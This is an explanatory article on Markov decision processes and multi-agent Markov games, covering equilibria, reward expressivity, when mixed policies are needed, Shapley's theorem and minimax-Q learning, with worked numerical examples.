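# Optimal policies and reward design in multi-agent Markov games

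## What are Markov decision processes, Markov games and equilibria?

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents acting in a shared environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, each agent chooses an action and receives its own reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on all the agents' actions. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman adopted it for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he credits that 1994 paper with introducing Markov games to the field.

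A designer who wants a program to behave in a certain way writes a reward function for it to maximise, so reward design depends on knowing what behaviour a given reward produces. Researchers usually assume that a single agent will follow an optimal policy and that several agents will play an equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy.

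### One agent: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a single agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by finite sets of states and actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number the agent receives for that move. "Markov" means that neither depends on how the agent reached s. The agent always knows which state it is in. Models in which it has only partial information about the state need a different theory.

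The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it shrinks later rewards. An agent that collects r₀ now and r₁ at the next step has a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and its task is to maximize the expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Littman points out that one can also read γ as the probability that play continues after each move. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* distinguishes Shapley's games, which end, from later ones that can go on forever.

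A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and the agent draws one at random. Either kind is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time step or earlier events. For example, "in this state, go left with probability 0.3" is a stationary stochastic rule. When the process runs for a fixed number of steps, the time step also matters, so the natural policies depend on both the state and the time step. A football team that is a goal down, for instance, plays differently in the last minute. The term Markov policy covers both stationary policies and those that also depend on the time step.

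Two functions measure how well a policy π does. The value V(s; π) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q(s, a; π) is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on. Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ]

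For each action a, the sum averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state over all possible next states. This average is Q*(s, a), the value of taking a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal value of s is the largest Q*(s, a) over the available actions.

Garrido-Merchán applies this to a corridor of three cells. The agent tries to step left or right, and it moves with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. No other move gives a reward, and γ is 0.9. For the middle cell, with the agent stepping right, the equation is V* = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V*, which gives about 0.976. The left-hand cell has a value of about 0.857. Stepping left from the middle is worth about 0.79, so an agent that has these numbers compares 0.976 with 0.79 and goes right. It doesn't need to plan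 further ahead, because the values already account for later steps.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

### Several agents: the Markov game

A Markov game extends an MDP to n agents. Each agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and the transition rule depends on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each agent also has its own reward function Rᵢ, which may depend on the whole joint action. The states and the discount factor are the same as in an MDP.

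*Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL* (Barakat, 2025) describes one step of play. All the agents observe the current state, and each draws an action from its own policy πᵢ without seeing the others' actions. Each agent then receives its own reward, and the environment moves to the next state. The list π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is called a policy profile. Because the agents randomise independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual action probabilities. Each agent has its own value function Vᵢ(s; π), which depends on the entire profile, so an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't.

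When n = 1, a Markov game is an MDP. When there is only one state, the agents play the same matrix game at every step, where a matrix game is a table that lists each agent's payoff for each joint action. The agents can still react to earlier rounds if they have memory, but not if their policies are stationary. If γ is also 0, only one round counts. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to extend results about one-shot games to Markov games. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) describes a Markov game, which has many agents and many states, as a merger of an MDP, which has one agent and many states, and a matrix game, which has many agents and one state.

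### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest matrix game with no deterministic equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, Player 2 pays Player 1 a dollar. Otherwise, Player 1 pays Player 2 a dollar. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

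If both players show heads, Player 2 would do better by switching to tails. Player 1 would then do better by switching to tails too, after which Player 2 would prefer heads, and then so would Player 1. They are then back where they started, having passed through all four cells of the table, so no pair of deterministic choices is stable.

A mixed policy gives positive probability to more than one action. Suppose Player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is better if q is above one half, and tails is better if q is below it. At exactly one half, both have an expected payoff of zero, so Player 1 is indifferent. By the same calculation, Player 2 is indifferent only when Player 1 also shows heads with probability one half. So in the stable pair of policies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability,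 and each breaks even on average.

The calculation is an instance of the indifference condition, under which every action that an agent plays with positive probability at a mixed equilibrium earns it the same expected payoff. Player 1 would therefore lose nothing by always playing heads if Player 2 kept tossing a fair coin, but Player 2 would then have a reason to stop tossing it.

### Best responses and equilibria

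A best response is a policy that maximises one agent's return while the other agents keep their policies fixed. A policy profile is stable, and is called a Nash equilibrium, when every agent's policy is a best response to the others.

In a Markov game, finding a best response to stationary policies is a single-agent problem. Deng and colleagues show this by fixing the policies of everyone but agent i, then averaging agent i's reward and the transition probabilities over the actions the others might draw. The averaged rewards and transitions depend only on the state and agent i's own action, so they define an MDP. At a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, each agent's policy solves the MDP defined by the other agents' equilibrium policies. This reduction requires the other agents' policies to stay fixed. When those agents are learning too, the MDP changes during training, so Garrido-Merchán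 treats the claim that an independent learner faces an MDP as an analogy that fails under simultaneous learning.

One can impose the Nash condition at the start of play only, or at every state. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of Markov policies that meets the stricter test. In the discounted game without a time limit, this means that for every state s, every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

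Vᵢ(s; π) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. The difference matters in states that play never reaches. Imagine a firm whose policy is to cut prices ruinously if a rival enters its market. The rival stays out, so the price cuts never happen, and neither firm can gain by deviating from the start. Yet if the rival did enter, the price cuts would hurt the first firm as well, and it would do better to drop them. The profile passes the Nash test at the start and fails it in the state after entry. Deng and colleagues count the exclusion of such empty threats among the attractions of Markov perfect equilibrium. They credit the general existence proof to the mathematician Arlington Fink: every discounted game with finitely many agents, states and actions has at least one such equilibrium in stationary policies.

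The stage game is the tool for studying a Markov game one state at a time. Take a value function Vᵢ for each agent, to stand for what happens later, and define agent i's payoff for each joint action a at state s as

uᵢ(a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′) ]

The Bellman equation maximises this same quantity, but in a Markov game it has a separate value for each agent and joint action. At each state, these values form the payoff table of a stage game. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the agents' strategies at each state form a Nash equilibrium of that state's stage game, with future rewards calculated by assuming that all agents keep following the same strategy profile.

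In an example from Garrido-Merchán, no joint policy maximizes both agents' expected returns. Two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, the environment moves to a state worth 10 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. Any other joint action leads to a state worth nothing to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2. There are no immediate rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
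|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 9, 0 | 0, 9 |
| Agent 1: B | 0, 9 | 0, 9 |

A single agent that controlled both choices would choose the 9 in the top-left cell. But agent 1 controls only the row, and agent 2 has a strong incentive to play B. Agent 1 gets a reward of 0 at every Nash equilibrium of this table.

Two weaker solution concepts do not require agents to randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions such that, when a mediator draws from it and privately tells each agent its action, no agent gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing from the mediator.

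### Opposed, shared and unrestricted rewards

Games can be classified by how the agents' rewards relate to one another. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so R₂ = −R₁, as in matching pennies. In a common-payoff game, all the agents have the same reward function, as when two robots each score a point whenever they lift a crate together. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Bowling and Veloso, however, apply "general-sum" to every game that is not zero-sum, including common-payoff games.

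Of the three cases, Garrido-Merchán regards "optimal" as unambiguous only in the common-payoff case, because a single number measures how well everyone is doing.

### What "optimal" means with more than one agent

An MDP by itself determines which policies are optimal for a single agent, but a Markov game does not in general do this for several agents, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. In matching pennies, for example, the player who wins when the coins match does best to play whichever side the other player chooses.

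A policy in a Markov game has no single value like V(s; π) in an MDP, because how well it does depends on the opponent. An experiment by Littman gives some idea of how large this effect can be. He used ordinary single-agent learning to train a program to play simplified soccer on a small grid against an opponent that moved at random. The resulting policy won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent, 26.1% against one that followed simple hand-written rules, and none against one trained specifically to beat it.

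Each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, so an equilibrium is defined as a set of policies that are best responses to one another. Bowling and Veloso caution that this is of limited help to a single agent, because its equilibrium policy is a best response only if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium, and a game may have several equilibria.

Agents can still do badly when each one's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so each agent can choose to defect without knowing anything about the other. Both then earn 1, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

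## Why can a single agent always do without randomising, and when does that fail?

A single agent in an MDP never needs to randomise, because a random choice between actions earns an average of what those actions earn, which can't exceed what the best one earns. The proof also has to account for how an action's value depends on what the agent does later. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a version that covers policies with memory as well as stationary ones.

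### The proof

Take any list v that assigns a number v(s) to each state, as a guess at what the states are worth. The Bellman operator T turns it into a new list:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ]

The operator T takes a list v, with one number for each state, and replaces each v(s) with the most the agent can expect if it starts in s, takes one action and then stops, collecting γv(s′) for the state s′ where it ends up. A list solves the Bellman optimality equation exactly when T leaves it unchanged.

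T is a contraction, meaning it brings any two lists closer together. Suppose u and v differ by at most d in every state. For each action, the sum averages the values of the next states and multiplies them by γ, so replacing u with v changes the sum by at most γd. The largest sum therefore also changes by at most γd, and so Tu and Tv differ by at most γd in every state. The equation can't have two different solutions, because T would leave both unchanged and so wouldn't bring them closer together. A solution exists because when T is applied repeatedly to any list, each change is at most γ times the previous one, so the lists converge to a solution. Call it w.

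Let q(s, a) be the sum inside the maximum when w supplies the later values. If the agent randomises in state s, choosing action a with probability π(a | s), its expected value is Σₐ π(a | s) q(s, a), which is linear in the probabilities. This weighted average is at most the largest q(s, a), and the agent achieves that maximum by putting all the probability on one best action. T therefore gives the same result whether we maximise over probabilities or over actions.

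The greedy policy takes a single action that maximises q in each state. Its values satisfy an equation like Bellman's, with the greedy action in place of the maximum. The contraction argument shows that this equation also has only one solution. Since w solves it, w is the value of the greedy policy.

It remains to show that no other policy does better, even one that randomises and uses the full history. Under any such policy, the expected value of the reward from one step at s plus γw(s′) is at most w(s), because w(s) is the maximum over all ways of playing that step. Applying the same bound at each later step shows that the expected discounted reward over H steps, plus γᴴ times the expected value of w at the state then reached, is also at most w(s). The last term goes to zero as H grows, so the full expected return is at most w(s). Hence w is V*, and the greedy policy, which is stationary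 and deterministic, is optimal from every state.

When the process runs for a fixed number of steps, the same argument works if we treat each pair of state and time step as a separate state, so some deterministic policy is still optimal.

### A three-state example

Grand-Clément's running example has a start state, a good state and a bad state. In the start state, the agent chooses between actions a₁ and a₂. Suppose a₁ leads to the good state with probability 0.8 and to the bad state otherwise, while a₂ has these probabilities reversed. Leaving the good state earns 1, leaving the bad state earns 0, and both states lead back to the start whatever the agent does. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

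If one guess is that every state is worth 0 and another is that every state is worth 10, the two are 9 apart after one application of T, 8.1 apart after two, and about 0.05 apart after fifty. Both converge to 3.79 for the start state, 4.41 for the good state and 3.41 for the bad one. With these values, a₁ is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 4.41 + 0.2 × 3.41) = 3.79 in the start state and a₂ is worth 3.25, so the greedy policy plays a₁.

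An agent that always plays a₁ with probability x reaches the good state with probability 0.2 + 0.6x, and its return from the start is about 4.74 × (0.2 + 0.6x). This return is 0.95 for x = 0, 2.37 for x = ½ and 3.79 for x = 1. Its graph is a straight line, so the highest point is at one end. If both actions led to the good state with probability one half, the line would be flat and every x would be optimal, including 0 and 1.

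When the agent has a real choice in more than one state, the return contains products of the action probabilities in different states, so its graph is no longer straight. The graph is straight only if the probabilities vary in one state at a time and the later values are held fixed, so the proof establishes the values first.

### What the theorem gives a reward designer

All optimal policies have the same value function, V*. A designer who knows the reward and the environment therefore knows the return from optimal play, whichever optimal policy the agent learns. Two optimal policies may still behave differently in states where more than one action is optimal.

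This depends on defining "optimal" as optimal from every state. A policy that is optimal only from the start may do anything in states it never visits, and Grand-Clément shows that mixing such policies can produce one that isn't optimal. In his example, an agent reaches a goal through one of two intermediate states. Always playing a₁ leads to the goal through the first state, and always playing a₂ leads there through the second. An agent that plays each action with probability one half in every state misses the goal half the time, because the action that works in one intermediate state fails in the other. Mixing policies that are optimal from every state never causes this problem.

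A designer can also make any chosen deterministic policy the only optimal one, provided the reward can depend on both the state and the action. A reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other is enough. Following the policy then earns 1/(1 − γ) from every state, and a policy that departs from it in some state, even occasionally, earns less from that state. This isn't much practical help, since a designer who can write such a reward already knows the right action in every state.

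No reward can make a randomising policy the only optimal one for a single agent. The value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its actions, so the mixture is optimal only if every action played with positive probability is optimal. The agent could do just as well by always playing any one of those actions. Suppose a designer wants an agent to inspect 30% of shipments at random. Any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to inspect all of them or none. In a game with several agents, however, a mixed profile can be the only equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

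### What a Markov reward cannot express

Designers often want something less specific than one particular policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A Markov reward depends only on the current step. For each kind, the paper finds tasks for which no Markov reward makes the agent's returns agree with the task.

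One of their examples is the instruction "always move in the same direction" in a grid. Four deterministic policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, then every direction is a best action in every cell, so a policy that goes left in one cell and up in the next is also optimal, even though it breaks the instruction. The instruction depends on how choices in different cells relate, but the Bellman equation evaluates each cell's choice separately. The same problem arises with only two states and two actions if the task is to use each action in exactly one state.

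Another example from Abel and colleagues depends on how optimality is defined. They compare policies by return from the start state, so two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches always tie. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no Markov reward can then rank one above the other. If the comparison covers every state, a reward of 1 for each prescribed action does separate them. But the four policies in the grid example can't be separated from their mixtures under either definition.

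To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies could have different returns, as long as each had a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

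They also give a method for finding a suitable reward or proving that there is none. For a fixed policy, the return is a linear function of the reward, because it is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with discounting. Requiring some policies to have equal returns, and higher returns than certain others, therefore gives a list of linear equations and inequalities that a standard linear program can solve. For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare them only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The designer has to know the environment, though, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both.

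### Agents that cannot tell states apart

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) drops that assumption and gives an example in which randomising helps. Stuart Armstrong's post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes the same example.

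Two states, 1a and 1b, look identical to the agent. In 1a, action A gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is, while B gives R and moves it to 1b. In 1b, B gives −R and leaves the agent where it is, while A gives R and moves it to 1a. The agent has no memory, so it must use the same rule in both states.

An agent that always plays A earns R at most once, on its first step if it starts in 1b. It then stays in 1a and earns −R at every step, for a discounted total of R − γR/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, that total is −8, and starting in 1a gives −10. Always playing B is just as bad. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected reward of 0 at every step. Because R can be arbitrarily large, the advantage of randomising can be too.

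The proof fails at the step about linear functions. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either state and plays A with probability p. With the same R and γ, its expected return is −9(1 − 2p)², a curve that peaks at p = ½, whereas the earlier example gave a straight line. The return is quadratic because the same p governs the choice in both states.

Armstrong stresses that the coin toss is best only among memoryless policies. An agent that can remember its last action can deterministically alternate between A and B, earning R at every step except perhaps the first. Its return is at least 8, compared with 10 for an agent that sees the state. One commenter on the post describes randomness as a way for an agent with no internal state to cope with an environment that has state.

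With enough memory, the original theorem applies again. Garrido-Merchán describes the standard construction, in which the agent keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every observation. For example, an agent might start with even odds that an object is in the left-hand room. If a sensor that is right 85% of the time twice reports that the object is there, the agent should be 97% sure. These probabilities serve as the state of a new, fully observed MDP, in which the agent can act optimally without randomising, although this MDP has infinitely many states.

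Singh and colleagues show that a memoryless agent may have no stationary policy that is best from every observation at once. Making one action more likely can raise the value of one observation and lower that of another, which never happens in an MDP.

### Limits on cost

In a constrained MDP, the agent seeks the highest return subject to a limit on some expected cost. For example, a delivery robot might have a fast route that earns 1 and causes one unit of wear, and a slow route that earns 0 and causes none. Its owner allows an average of 0.3 units of wear per trip. The only stationary deterministic policy within the limit is to take the slow route every time, which earns nothing. Taking the fast route with probability 0.3 also meets the limit and earns an average of 0.3 per trip.

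The owner can't get this behaviour by subtracting a penalty for wear from the reward. The robot always takes the fast route if the penalty is below 1 and always takes the slow route if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the robot is indifferent, so every probability is optimal, including 0.3.

Geometry explains why constraints lead to randomising. A policy can be described by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Grand-Clément shows that the return is a linear function of these frequencies, and that the possible frequencies form a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on such a solid always has a maximum at a corner, which gives a second way to prove the theorem. A cost limit cuts off part of the solid, creating new corners along the old edges, where each point is a mixture of two deterministic policies.

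More constraints may require more mixing, but the amount needed is limited. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result of Feinberg and Rothblum that with W constraints, the agent need only draw one of W + 1 deterministic policies at the start and stick to it. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state.

*Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) gives medical decisions as a case where a deterministic policy may be preferable even if it earns a lower return than a randomised one. In its tests, the loss was negligible for most problems but larger for tasks that involved crossing a grid in a limited number of steps.

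### Worst-case transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and it maximises its worst-case return. An imagined opponent, called nature, picks the probabilities that minimise this return. Whether randomising helps depends on whether nature can adapt its choice to the agent's action.

Suppose first that nature can choose separately for each action. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one next state is worth 10 and another is worth 0. The first action reaches the better state with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the second with probability 0.7. Before discounting, the first action is worth 6 in the worst case and the second is worth 7, so the agent should take the second. Mixing the two would give a worst-case value between 6 and 7. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity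 Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui with the general result, from 2005, that robust MDPs of this kind always have a stationary deterministic optimal policy.

The result fails when nature must fix the probabilities for all the actions in a state together, before the agent draws its action. In a version of the three-state example, the agent knows that one action always leads to the good state and the other always to the bad state, but not which is which. If it always plays the same action, its worst-case return is 0, because that action may be the bad one. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it reaches the good state half the time in either case, for a return of 2.37. This is matching pennies, with nature as the player who wins on a mismatch.

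Memory helps even more than randomising here. Since the probabilities never change, the agent can choose its first action at random, see which state it leads to, and play the right action from then on. By Grand-Clément's formula, this guarantees 4.29, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knew the right action from the start. But if nature may also choose any probability in between, it can make both actions lead to the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

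For robust MDPs in which nature chooses separately for each state but not for each action, *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that stationary randomised policies are enough and deterministic ones generally are not. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the inputs are all whole numbers and simple fractions, but the best stationary policy plays one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. At that probability, nature's two extreme choices give the agent the same return, about 0.85, while either deterministic policy guarantees nothing. If the uncertainty set also links the probabilities in different states, every optimal policy may need both randomness and memory.

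A robust MDP has only one agent with a reward to maximise, but Garrido-Merchán points out that its worst-case Bellman equation is that of a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which the opponent picks the transitions. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes work that uses such a game to determine when certain robust MDPs have a deterministic optimum. The test is whether the game has a saddle point, which is another name for a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. In the coin-tossing example, no pair of deterministic choices is a saddle point.

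## Why do some Markov games have no deterministic equilibrium?

Some Markov games have no deterministic equilibrium because an opponent can exploit an agent whose next action it can predict. In one state of an MDP, the expected return is linear in the probability of taking an action, so it peaks when that probability is 0 or 1. In a zero-sum game, the return an agent can guarantee is the minimum of several linear functions, one for each action the opponent might take. This minimum can peak at a probability between 0 and 1, in which case the agent does best by randomizing. Shapley's 1953 theorem extends this analysis from one-shot games to games with many states.

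### Shapley's theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, one reward function R is enough, with Player 1 maximising it and Player 2 minimising it. Start with a matrix M of payoffs to Player 1, who picks the row a while Player 2 picks the column b. If Player 1 mixes the rows with probabilities x(a), it can count on at least the average payoff in its worst column. The value of the matrix is the most it can guarantee in this way:

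val[M] = maxₓ min_b Σₐ x(a) M(a, b)

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, Player 2 has a mixture that holds Player 1 to exactly this number. Shapley's step was to put val where the Bellman equation has a maximum:

(Tv)(s) = val [ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) ( R(s, a, b, s′) + γv(s′) ) ]

The matrix inside the brackets is the stage game at s. It has one entry for each pair of actions, with v giving the values of later states. If Player 2 has only one action in every state, the matrix has a single column and T is the ordinary Bellman operator.

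T is still a contraction. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than ε, its value can't change by more than ε either, because each player could keep its old mixture and lose at most ε. The rest of the single-agent argument still applies, so T leaves exactly one list, w, unchanged.

Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* shows that w gives the value of the whole game. Suppose Player 1 uses, in every state, an optimal mixture for the stage game built from w. Then the expected reward at s plus γw(s′) is at least w(s), whatever Player 2 does and however much of the history it remembers. Applying this bound at every step shows that Player 1's return is at least w(s). By the same argument, Player 2 can hold that return to at most w(s). Both players therefore have stationary optimal policies, but these may be mixed, because an optimal mixture for a stage game may put probability on several actions.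 If a player's mixture falls short by at most ε in each stage game, the player loses at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10ε when γ is 0.9.

Instead of using a discount factor, Shapley assumed that every move had some chance of ending the game. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) follows the original argument. If the chance of ending is always at least 0.1 and no payoff exceeds 3, for instance, the expected total can't exceed 30, and T shrinks differences by a factor of 0.9. Littman notes that Shapley's work predates the definition of MDPs in 1957, so there was a proof that applying T repeatedly converges for games before anyone had stated the single-agent problem.

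### A game with two states

Suppose a game alternates between state 0 and state 1 whatever the players do, with γ = 0.9. In state 0 they play matching pennies. In state 1, Player 2 pays Player 1 these amounts:

| State 1 | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 0 | 3 |
| Player 1: down | 2 | −1 |

If Player 1 plays up with probability p, its expected payoff is 2 − 2p against left and 4p − 1 against right. The lower of the two is −1 at p = 0 and 0 at p = 1, and it peaks at 1 when p = ½, where the two payoffs are equal. So the matrix has a value of 1. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to this value by playing left with probability ⅔, which gives both up and down an expected payoff of 1. Matching pennies has a value of 0, and each player chooses each action with probability ½.

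Since the players can't affect which state comes next, future rewards add the same amount to every entry of a stage game and leave the best mixed strategies unchanged. The values satisfy V(0) = 0.9V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9V(0), which gives V(0) = 4.737 and V(1) = 5.263. Applying T repeatedly, starting from zero in both states, gives (0, 1), then (0.9, 1), then (0.9, 1.81). After fifty rounds, both values are within 0.03 of the solution.

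If Player 1 uses a deterministic policy and Player 2 knows it, Player 1 loses a dollar at every visit to state 0. In state 1, Player 1 can guarantee 0 by playing up, but only −1 by playing down. From state 0, it can therefore guarantee at most −1/(1 − 0.81) = −5.263. Memory doesn't help, because an opponent who knows the policy can still predict each move. Mixing is worth one dollar more at every step, for a discounted total of 10.

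Player 2's best deterministic policy concedes 1 in state 0 and 2 in state 1, for a total of 14.737 from state 0. At an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the most Player 1 can guarantee must equal the least Player 2 can hold it to. With deterministic policies, these values are −5.263 and 14.737, so no deterministic equilibrium exists.

The mixtures change when actions affect the next state. Suppose the game stays in state 0 for another round whenever both players show heads. Player 1 still wins its dollar, but it waits longer for state 1, where it does better. V(0) falls to about 3.90, and both players now show heads with probability 0.58. Player 1 shows heads more often, even though winning that way has become less valuable, because if it kept to one half, Player 2 would always show heads. Raghavan, in a survey of algorithms for stochastic games, asks for algorithms that finish in finitely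 many arithmetic steps. No such algorithm could give the exact value here, because the value contains √190 and every number in the game's description is a fraction.

### Why no agent gains by mixing

The indifference condition holds because an agent that earned less from one of its actions than from another could do better by playing the better one more often. In the two-state game, Player 1 would therefore get the same 4.737 by always playing heads and up.

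When an agent's opponents in a Markov game play fixed stationary policies, the agent faces an MDP, so its best deterministic policy does at least as well as any mixed one. But if Player 1 switched to always playing heads and up, Player 2 could respond with tails and left, and Player 1's return would fall to −5.263.

An agent's equilibrium probabilities therefore come from the other agent's payoffs. Player 1 plays up half the time because that gives Player 2 the same expected payoff from left and right. The earlier example of inspecting 30% of shipments works the same way once the shipper is an agent too. Suppose the shipper gains 3 by cheating if nobody inspects and loses 7 if someone does. With inspection probability p, the shipper is indifferent between cheating and not cheating when 3(1 − p) = 7p, so p = 0.3. If inspecting benefits the inspector only when the shipper cheats, inspecting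 30% at random is part of the only equilibrium.

### What a mixed policy might represent

If an agent gains nothing by mixing, it has no obvious reason to choose the equilibrium probabilities. The usual explanation is that mixing conceals its choice from its opponent. Littman says an agent needs to choose randomly because it is uncertain of its opponent's current move and the opponent might predict its own. He came to the problem through a video game called sumo, when he realised that a good player needs some random behaviour to fool its opponent.

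This works well for zero-sum games. Player 1 could publish its mixed policy for the two-state game and still be sure of 4.737, provided it kept each draw secret until both players had moved. But mixed equilibria also occur when no player gains by hiding its action. If two drivers each earn 1 when they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, both tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, even though each would prefer that the other could predict their choice.

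Critics of Littman's 1994 experiments asked why an agent that keeps learning should randomise at all, since it can adjust if it plays one action too often and the opponent takes advantage. Littman accepts that continual learning is sometimes appropriate, but thinks it reasonable to want training to produce a policy that performs well without further learning.

On another reading, Player 1's mixture describes what Player 2 believes about Player 1. Player 1 chooses a definite action, Player 2 doesn't know which, and the equilibrium requires every action that Player 2 thinks possible to be a best response for Player 1. Nobody has to pick probabilities, so indifference is no longer a puzzle. However, the equilibrium then predicts what the agents expect, not how often each action occurs. With three or more agents, we must also assume that any two agents hold the same beliefs about a third, and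 it isn't clear why they would if their experiences differ.

John Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem shows how these frequencies can arise without the players randomizing. Suppose the table for state 1 is a one-shot game in which Player 1 also gets a small bonus for playing up, and Player 2 gets one for playing left. Each bonus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1, and each player sees only its own. At equilibrium, Player 1 plays up exactly when its bonus exceeds about 0.051, and Player 2 plays left exactly when its bonus exceeds about 0.032. Each player prefers the action it takes, but an observer who can't see the bonuses sees Player 1 play up 49.5% of the time and Player 2 play left 67.5% of the time, close to the mixed equilibrium of 50% and 66.7%. With bonuses of at most 0.01, the figures are 49.9% and 66.8%. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite one-shot games, every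 mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like these as the bonuses shrink to zero.

The theorem helps only if such disturbances exist and the other players can't observe them. In a Markov game, the disturbances would also have to change between visits to a state. If Player 1's bonus stayed the same, Player 1 would play the same action every time it reached state 1, and an opponent that remembered past play would notice. Two programs with fixed, known rewards have no private bonuses unless a designer adds them.

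A program with a stochastic policy draws random numbers, so we don't need purification to explain how it mixes. It is harder to explain how training finds the right probabilities, because at equilibrium the agent could earn the same expected reward with different ones.

### Minimax-Q and simulated soccer

Q-learning, the standard single-agent method at the time, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of each action's value and favours the action with the highest estimate. It therefore tends towards deterministic policies. In 1994, Littman proposed a version for zero-sum games called minimax-Q, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) for each pair of actions. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate for the actions the players took:

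Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γV(s′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each new observation moves the estimate. A linear program finds V(s′), the value of the matrix of current estimates at s′, and the mixture that achieves it. The algorithm thus calculates the agent's probabilities from the opponent's possible replies.

Littman couldn't prove at first that the estimates converge, but he and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out sufficient conditions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these are that the players try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

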